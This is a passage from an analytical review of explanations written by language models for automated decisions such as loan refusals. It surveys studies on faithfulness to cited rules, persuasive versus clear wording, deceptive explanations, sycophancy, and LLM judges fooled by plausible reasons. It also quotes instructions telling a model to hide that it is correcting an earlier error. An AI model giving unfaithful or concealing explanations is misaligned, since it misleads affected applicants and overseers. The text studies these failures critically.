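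The deployer's instructions also affect how much a model relies on the passages it is given. Lai and Huang (2026), in *FutureBench*, gave models false passages about events the models had learned about in training. A prompt to check the passages but give them priority made all five models tested adopt more false answers. A prompt that warned of misleading passages and gave priority to the model's own knowledge reversed most of this damage. The second prompt would be wrong for an agency whose documents are the law, because the agency would want its chatbot to follow them.

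### Is a supporting source enough?

For most everyday questions, it does not matter whether the model used the page it cites. Someone who only wants to know the capital of Germany has her answer if the page is reliable and names Berlin. But a model that looks for a source to fit its answer may pass over others that contradict it, so one supporting page is weaker evidence when the sources disagree.

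The reply fails when an agency presents the citation as the basis for its decision. Suppose the agency stops a woman's payment because she took eight days to explain an absence, and cites a rule that allows five. She points out that she was in hospital, and that the rule allows ten days for people who were. If the decision came from the rule, her objection should change it. But if the model was repeating a deadline from its training data, the agency could add the exception to the documents, run the case again and get the same result. Her objection would be correct, but the rule it concerns would have had no effect on her case. The agency would also have given her a false account of how it decided. The CJEU requires an explanation of the procedure "actually applied" when a decision is fully automated.

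Human judges also sometimes reach a conclusion first and look for authority afterwards, and we assess their written reasons without asking what went on in their heads. But we expect a judge who learns that the authority doesn't apply to reconsider, and the agency can test whether its system would do the same.

Removing a rule and changing it can give opposite results when testing whether a system used it. Qwen2.5-7B could produce 191 claims from memory but changed them when the passages changed. The model can often give the same answer without the passages, which makes the source look unnecessary, but its answer follows the passages when we alter them, which makes the source look decisive. The second result is the relevant one for a decision under a rule, because the claimant needs to know that a different rule would have led to a different outcome. The agency could change "five" to "seven"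 in the retrieved rule, run her case again and see whether the deadline in the answer changes too. This takes one extra run per claim, or a few if the answers vary, which is little work before stopping someone's payment.

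## Persuasive wording and its effect on readers

Two letters can give the same true reason for a refusal but affect the reader differently because one is clearer or more convincing. The wording may help readers understand the decision, or only make them more willing to accept it.

### From scores to sentences

In *Explingo*, Zytek, Pido and colleagues (2024) built a system in which one language model turns feature attributions into prose and another grades the result. The first model receives each feature's name, value and SHAP value, and a line about what is being predicted. For example, given a house with 2,090 square feet of living space and a SHAP value of 16,382.07 for that feature, the model writes that the space adds about $16,400 to the predicted price.

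The grader compares the prose with the list and marks the prose as accurate or inaccurate. It also scores completeness and how well the style matches sample texts from the deployer. On 50 test texts, its accuracy ratings matched a human's 48 times, and it marked one of the 16 inaccurate texts as accurate. But the researchers had adjusted the grader's instructions on these same 50 texts until it did well, so it would probably do worse on new ones.

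Adding five handwritten samples to the instructions made the prose more natural, but the grader marked fewer texts as accurate. The score for style match rose from 2.5 to 3.6 out of 4, while the share of texts marked accurate fell from 100 to 78 per cent. Grading errors may explain some of this drop, because the grader had no averages to check words such as "larger" against.

Zytek and colleagues had also planned a grade for texts that were accurate but misleading. They dropped it because neither people nor the model could apply it consistently. The grader would therefore pass a letter that cites "length of credit history" even if the applicant's 24-year-old file had counted as too old, not too short.

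*How good is my story?* (2024) describes another check, in which a language model extracts the claims from the prose and software compares them with the attribution scores. This doesn't work for assumptions that the writing model adds, such as why a feature matters, because the scores don't cover them. The paper explores other measures for these assumptions, such as perplexity, which is how poorly a language model predicts a text. Low perplexity suggests that a claim is plausible, but not that the scoring model used it.

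Such assumptions often turn a list into a story. Van den Bulck and colleagues distinguish descriptions, which only restate the scores in sentences, from narratives, which connect the features and the decision through cause and effect. In *Tell Me a Story! Narrative-Driven XAI with Large Language Models*, Martens, Hinns and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 write narratives from SHAP values. In one, GPT-4 wrote that a student's poor health could be affecting their ability to focus. The SHAP values showed how much health counted in the prediction but contained no information about the student's focus.

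Members of the public found these narratives convincing in 93.2 per cent of cases, and data scientists in 77.8 per cent. Five of the 36 data scientists objected that the narratives contained assumptions that might be wrong. The paper's own example wrongly describes a refused loan applicant, who rents, as living in their own house.

The narratives did help people understand the model. In another survey, 68 people answered questions about a credit model's decisions, sometimes with a narrative and sometimes with a SHAP chart:

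| Task | With a narrative | With a chart |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the right summary of the decision | 83.8% | 33.8% |
| Say how changing two features would affect it | 64.7% | 48.5% |
| Pick the statement that matches the explanation | 67.6% | 61.7% |
| Make the same credit decision as the model | 44.1% | 44.1% |

The first two differences are statistically significant. The last row is also encouraging, because people understood the model better without agreeing with it more often. But SHAP charts are hard for most people to read, so a plain list of reasons might have worked as well as a story.

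### When an AI gives advice

Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, tested whether explanations help people make correct decisions. They recruited 320 people online. Half predicted whether a student would pass a class, and the other half predicted whether someone earned more than $108,000 a year. Each participant saw a table of facts about a person and a prediction by GPT-4o, which was right about 70 per cent of the time. Participants then made their own prediction, rated their confidence and learned whether they were right. They did this 20 times, after six practice cases.

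A quarter of the participants saw only the prediction. The others also saw an explanation, which was neutral, mildly persuasive or extremely persuasive. For example, GPT-4o predicted that a manager who worked 28 hours a week had a high income. The neutral explanation was that she worked less than full-time but bonuses could make up for this. The extreme version described her hours as a strategic choice and compared her degree to a sword.

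The researchers predicted that more persuasive explanations would increase reliance on the AI (the share of cases in which participants followed it) and reduce accuracy. Accuracy didn't differ significantly between the four versions (F(3,312) = 0.91, p = 0.44). Reliance did (F(3,312) = 3.15, p = 0.03), but it didn't rise steadily with persuasiveness.

| What participants saw | Reliance compared with the prediction alone | Participants more accurate than the AI |
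|---|---|---|
| Prediction alone | | 24 of 80 |
| Neutral explanation | Higher (p = 0.03) | 25 of 80 |
| Mildly persuasive explanation | Higher, but only marginally significant (p < 0.09) | 18 of 80 |
| Extremely persuasive explanation | No significant difference | 19 of 80 |

The type of explanation had a small effect on reliance, accounting for about 3 per cent of the variation. Only the neutral wording clearly increased reliance, so a deployer can't prevent over-reliance just by avoiding persuasive language. Marusich and colleagues suggest that participants may not have found the extreme explanations convincing.

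Participants who saw explanations followed the AI more often but did not become more accurate, and an exploratory analysis suggests why. Participants followed correct predictions more often than wrong ones, but explanations increased their reliance on wrong predictions at least as much as on correct ones. In an invented example, the AI is right in 70 of 100 cases. Someone who sees only the predictions follows 60 of the 70 right ones and 18 of the 30 wrong ones, so she gets 60 + 12 = 72 cases right. With explanations, she follows 63 right predictions and 21 wrong ones, and gets 63 + 9 = 72 right. She follows the AI 84 times instead of 78 and catches fewer of its mistakes, but her accuracy stays the same.

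Two other exploratory results are weaker. Participants took longest to decide after reading the extreme explanations, although their times varied widely. Fewer people outperformed the AI after reading either persuasive version than after reading the neutral one or no explanation, but this difference was not significant. The explanations had no clear effect on how well participants' confidence matched their accuracy. The researchers later gave GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 the same prompts and found broadly similar differences in style, but they didn't test the new texts on people.

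*Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025) examines what happens when the AI is wrong. The 589 participants rated statements from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true), saw an AI's verdict and could then change their rating. Some also saw an explanation. The main analysis covers 11,780 ratings of news headlines.

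A wrong verdict alone raised belief in false headlines by an estimated 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72. Adding a deceptive explanation increased these effects by 0.32 and 0.72 points. Deceptive explanations also changed people's ratings more than honest ones did. Part of that difference may come from the measure, because an honest explanation often confirms what a reader already believes, so the reader's rating has less room to change.

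Participants who did better on a test of reflective thinking were not significantly less affected. Explanations whose reasons didn't support their conclusion were less persuasive, so readers did notice some bad arguments. But a logically valid argument can start from a false claim, and someone refused a loan could follow every step without realising that the lender had her income wrong.

Fan, Zhang and Yuan found in *When AI Persuades* (2026) that people trusted wrong answers with misleading explanations almost as much as right answers with ordinary explanations.

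Explanations sometimes improve decisions. Marusich and colleagues cite a mushroom-picking experiment in which explanations helped, but also a review of many experiments in which explanations based on features or rules often didn't improve decisions any more than the prediction alone. In their own earlier work, people made better decisions when they also saw how uncertain the prediction was. Danry and colleagues describe an experiment in which people became better at spotting flawed arguments when an AI asked them questions instead of giving explanations.

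The participants in these studies were much like a loan officer reading an AI's recommendation. This matters to applicants, many of whom depend on such an employee to catch mistakes. Huang and Grote point out that when a person makes the final decision, an applicant who wants to contest it also needs to understand how that person used the recommendation.

The same problem can weaken a human review after a refusal. If the reviewer first reads a fluent explanation of why the system was right, she may be less likely to notice a mistake. A lender could have her read the file and write down her own view before she sees the explanation. Danry and colleagues cite an experiment on food choices in which limiting people's access to the AI's recommendation reduced over-reliance, although participants found this more demanding.

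### When the reader is the one refused

There is much less evidence about people subject to a decision. John-Mathews (2021), in *Some Critical and Ethical Perspectives on the Empirical Turn of AI Interpretability*, asked 800 people to imagine that an algorithm had refused them a loan. Half read that the algorithm used gender and that the applicant was a woman, while the other half read about the same application without any mention of gender. John-Mathews based the case on a real record of a woman whom the model would have accepted if she had been a man.

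Within each half, one group of 100 got no explanation. The other groups saw a table of points for each answer, a chart of Shapley values, or two counterfactuals about the size and length of the loan. Participants could then comment on the decision. A good explanation should lead them to criticize the sexist refusal more than the other one.

| Explanation | Critical comments, sexist refusal | Critical comments, other refusal |
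|---|---|---|
| Points table | 51% | 35% |
| Shapley chart | 55% | 44% |
| Counterfactuals | 38% | 39% |

People who saw the counterfactuals criticised the two refusals equally often. Among those who read about the sexist refusal, the counterfactuals cut the share who made a critical comment from 55 per cent without an explanation to 38 per cent. They also seemed to reduce people's wish to contest the refusal, which the paper reports as falling from 58 to 37 per cent, but that drop was not statistically significant. Participants answered on a scale from −2 to 2, so these two figures are probably average ratings, not shares of people.

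The counterfactuals influenced readers more by what they left out than by their wording. They omitted gender, which the introduction had listed among the inputs. According to one, people who had asked for €1,500 would even have been accepted if they had asked for €3,000 to €4,000. A reader working out what to change may pay less attention to whether the refusal was fair. John-Mathews (2021), in *Critical Empirical Study on Black-box Explanations in AI*, similarly found that explanations added to a black-box model can withhold information by diverting people's attention.

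The points table showed that women got 37 points and men 39. This made people more critical, although the applicant was nine points short, so two more would not have been enough. The Shapley chart didn't significantly increase critical comments, but people who saw it rated the sexist refusal as less fair and less trustworthy than the other refusal.

Some readers may find such faults more easily than others. When the counterfactuals are left out, people with higher education criticised the sexist refusal more often than the other refusal (62 against 46 per cent). Among people without it, the difference was smaller and not significant (40 against 31 per cent). John-Mathews worries that relying on readers to expose unfair decisions would therefore increase existing inequalities. The study didn't test whether the two groups differed significantly, so the evidence for an effect of education is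 only suggestive.

People do object when an explanation reveals the fault. In *Blaming Humans and Machines* (2023), participants judged hiring decisions as more unfair when the reason given was openly discriminatory than when it was based on experience or when no reason was given. The paper notes that employers wouldn't give a discriminatory reason in practice, because it would expose them to legal action. An employer that discriminates would be more likely to cite experience.

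### Selecting text that people like

John-Mathews argues that a company can hide a fault without intending to. If it tried several kinds of explanation on customers and kept the one that attracted the least criticism, in this experiment it would choose the counterfactuals, which did the most to hide the sexism.

Training on human approval can have a similar effect on a language model. In a common form of this training, people compare two answers to the same request and pick the better one. A second model learns to predict their choices, and developers train the language model to write answers that the second model scores highly.

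Raters can judge how an explanation reads, but they usually can't see what produced the decision. Suppose one draft of a refusal letter gives the applicant's 24-year-old credit file as the reason, and another gives her card debt. Most raters would probably prefer the second, even if the scoring model had counted the age of the file against her. If many comparisons go this way, the model that writes the letters learns to give reasons that sound right. The effect should be smaller when raters can check the facts, because they can reward true explanations.

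Danry and colleagues mention a related problem called sycophancy, in which a model trained on human feedback learns to match users' beliefs rather than the truth. Neither their experiment nor Marusich's measured how much this training contributes to misleading explanations.

Replacing the human raters with language models may not help. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) tested 14 models as judges of other models' answers. Adding a plain but plausible explanation to a wrong answer lowered the judges' average rejection rate by 12.7 percentage points, about as much as deliberate persuasion did (12.5 points). Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna were exceptions and rejected wrong answers more often when they saw explanations. A deployer that has a model grade its letters should therefore give the grader the attribution scores, as Zytek and colleagues did, and not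 just ask which letter is better.

John-Mathews proposes two ways to avoid selecting explanations that hide faults. Regulators could set a standard that doesn't depend on users' reactions and have auditors apply it. Alternatively, companies could include unfair decisions in their tests and check whether readers recognise them. These tests would need many kinds of readers, since an explanation that alerts graduates may not alert everyone else. They would also cover only the faults that companies had thought to include.

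### Clear writing and persuasive writing

Applicants should still get well-written letters rather than raw scores. Martens and colleagues' narratives helped readers understand a credit model, and the GDPR requires clear and plain language. A refusal is also bad news, so it makes sense to be polite about it.

A tactful letter can mislead. If a lender writes that it can't offer a loan "at this time", the applicant may think waiting will help. *LLMs for Explainable Business Decision-Making* includes instructions for a model that has made a wrong loan decision and must try again. The instructions tell it to write to the applicant in a polite, encouraging tone and give no sign that it is correcting an earlier decision. This may be harmless during development, when no applicant has seen the first message. But a lender that used the same instructions with real customers would hide its mistake from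 them.

Tone may also vary between groups of applicants. *Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models* (2026) suggests comparing features such as length, emotional tone and certainty, which software can measure without access to the model. This comparison could reveal, for example, whether women get warmer letters than men for the same refusal. The paper leaves out factual correctness because checking it would require experts or known right answers, so a lender would have to test that separately.

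The difference between clear and persuasive writing is easier to see in two invented letters about the same refusal:

> We considered your application with great care. Responsible lending means protecting our customers from debts they may struggle to repay. Given your payment history, we are confident that this is the right decision for you.

> We are sorry to tell you that we have refused your loan. The main reason is that our records show two missed payments, in March and June 2025. If either record is wrong, please tell us and we will check it and look at your application again.

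Both letters are polite and easy to read, but only the second would show someone who had never missed a payment that the lender had made a mistake. In the first, the lender gives her nothing to check and asks her to accept its confidence as a reason.

A lender can test this difference by checking whether a letter helps people tell right decisions from wrong ones. It could plant errors in some volunteers' own records and count how many people challenge each kind of refusal. Suppose it tries three letters on 900 correct refusals and 100 wrong ones each, with these invented results:

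| Letter | Wrong refusals challenged | Correct refusals challenged | Difference in rates | Total challenges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present letter | 40 of 100 (40%) | 270 of 900 (30%) | 10 points | 310 |
| Persuasive letter | 20 of 100 (20%) | 90 of 900 (10%) | 10 points | 110 |
| Clear letter | 70 of 100 (70%) | 180 of 900 (20%) | 50 points | 250 |

The persuasive letter makes people less likely to challenge any refusal, but no better at recognising a wrong one. A lender that only counted complaints would choose it, and 80 of the 100 people with a wrong refusal would accept the decision, compared with 30 under the clear letter. The clear letter also leads to fewer challenges than the present letter, because more people can see that their refusal was correct.
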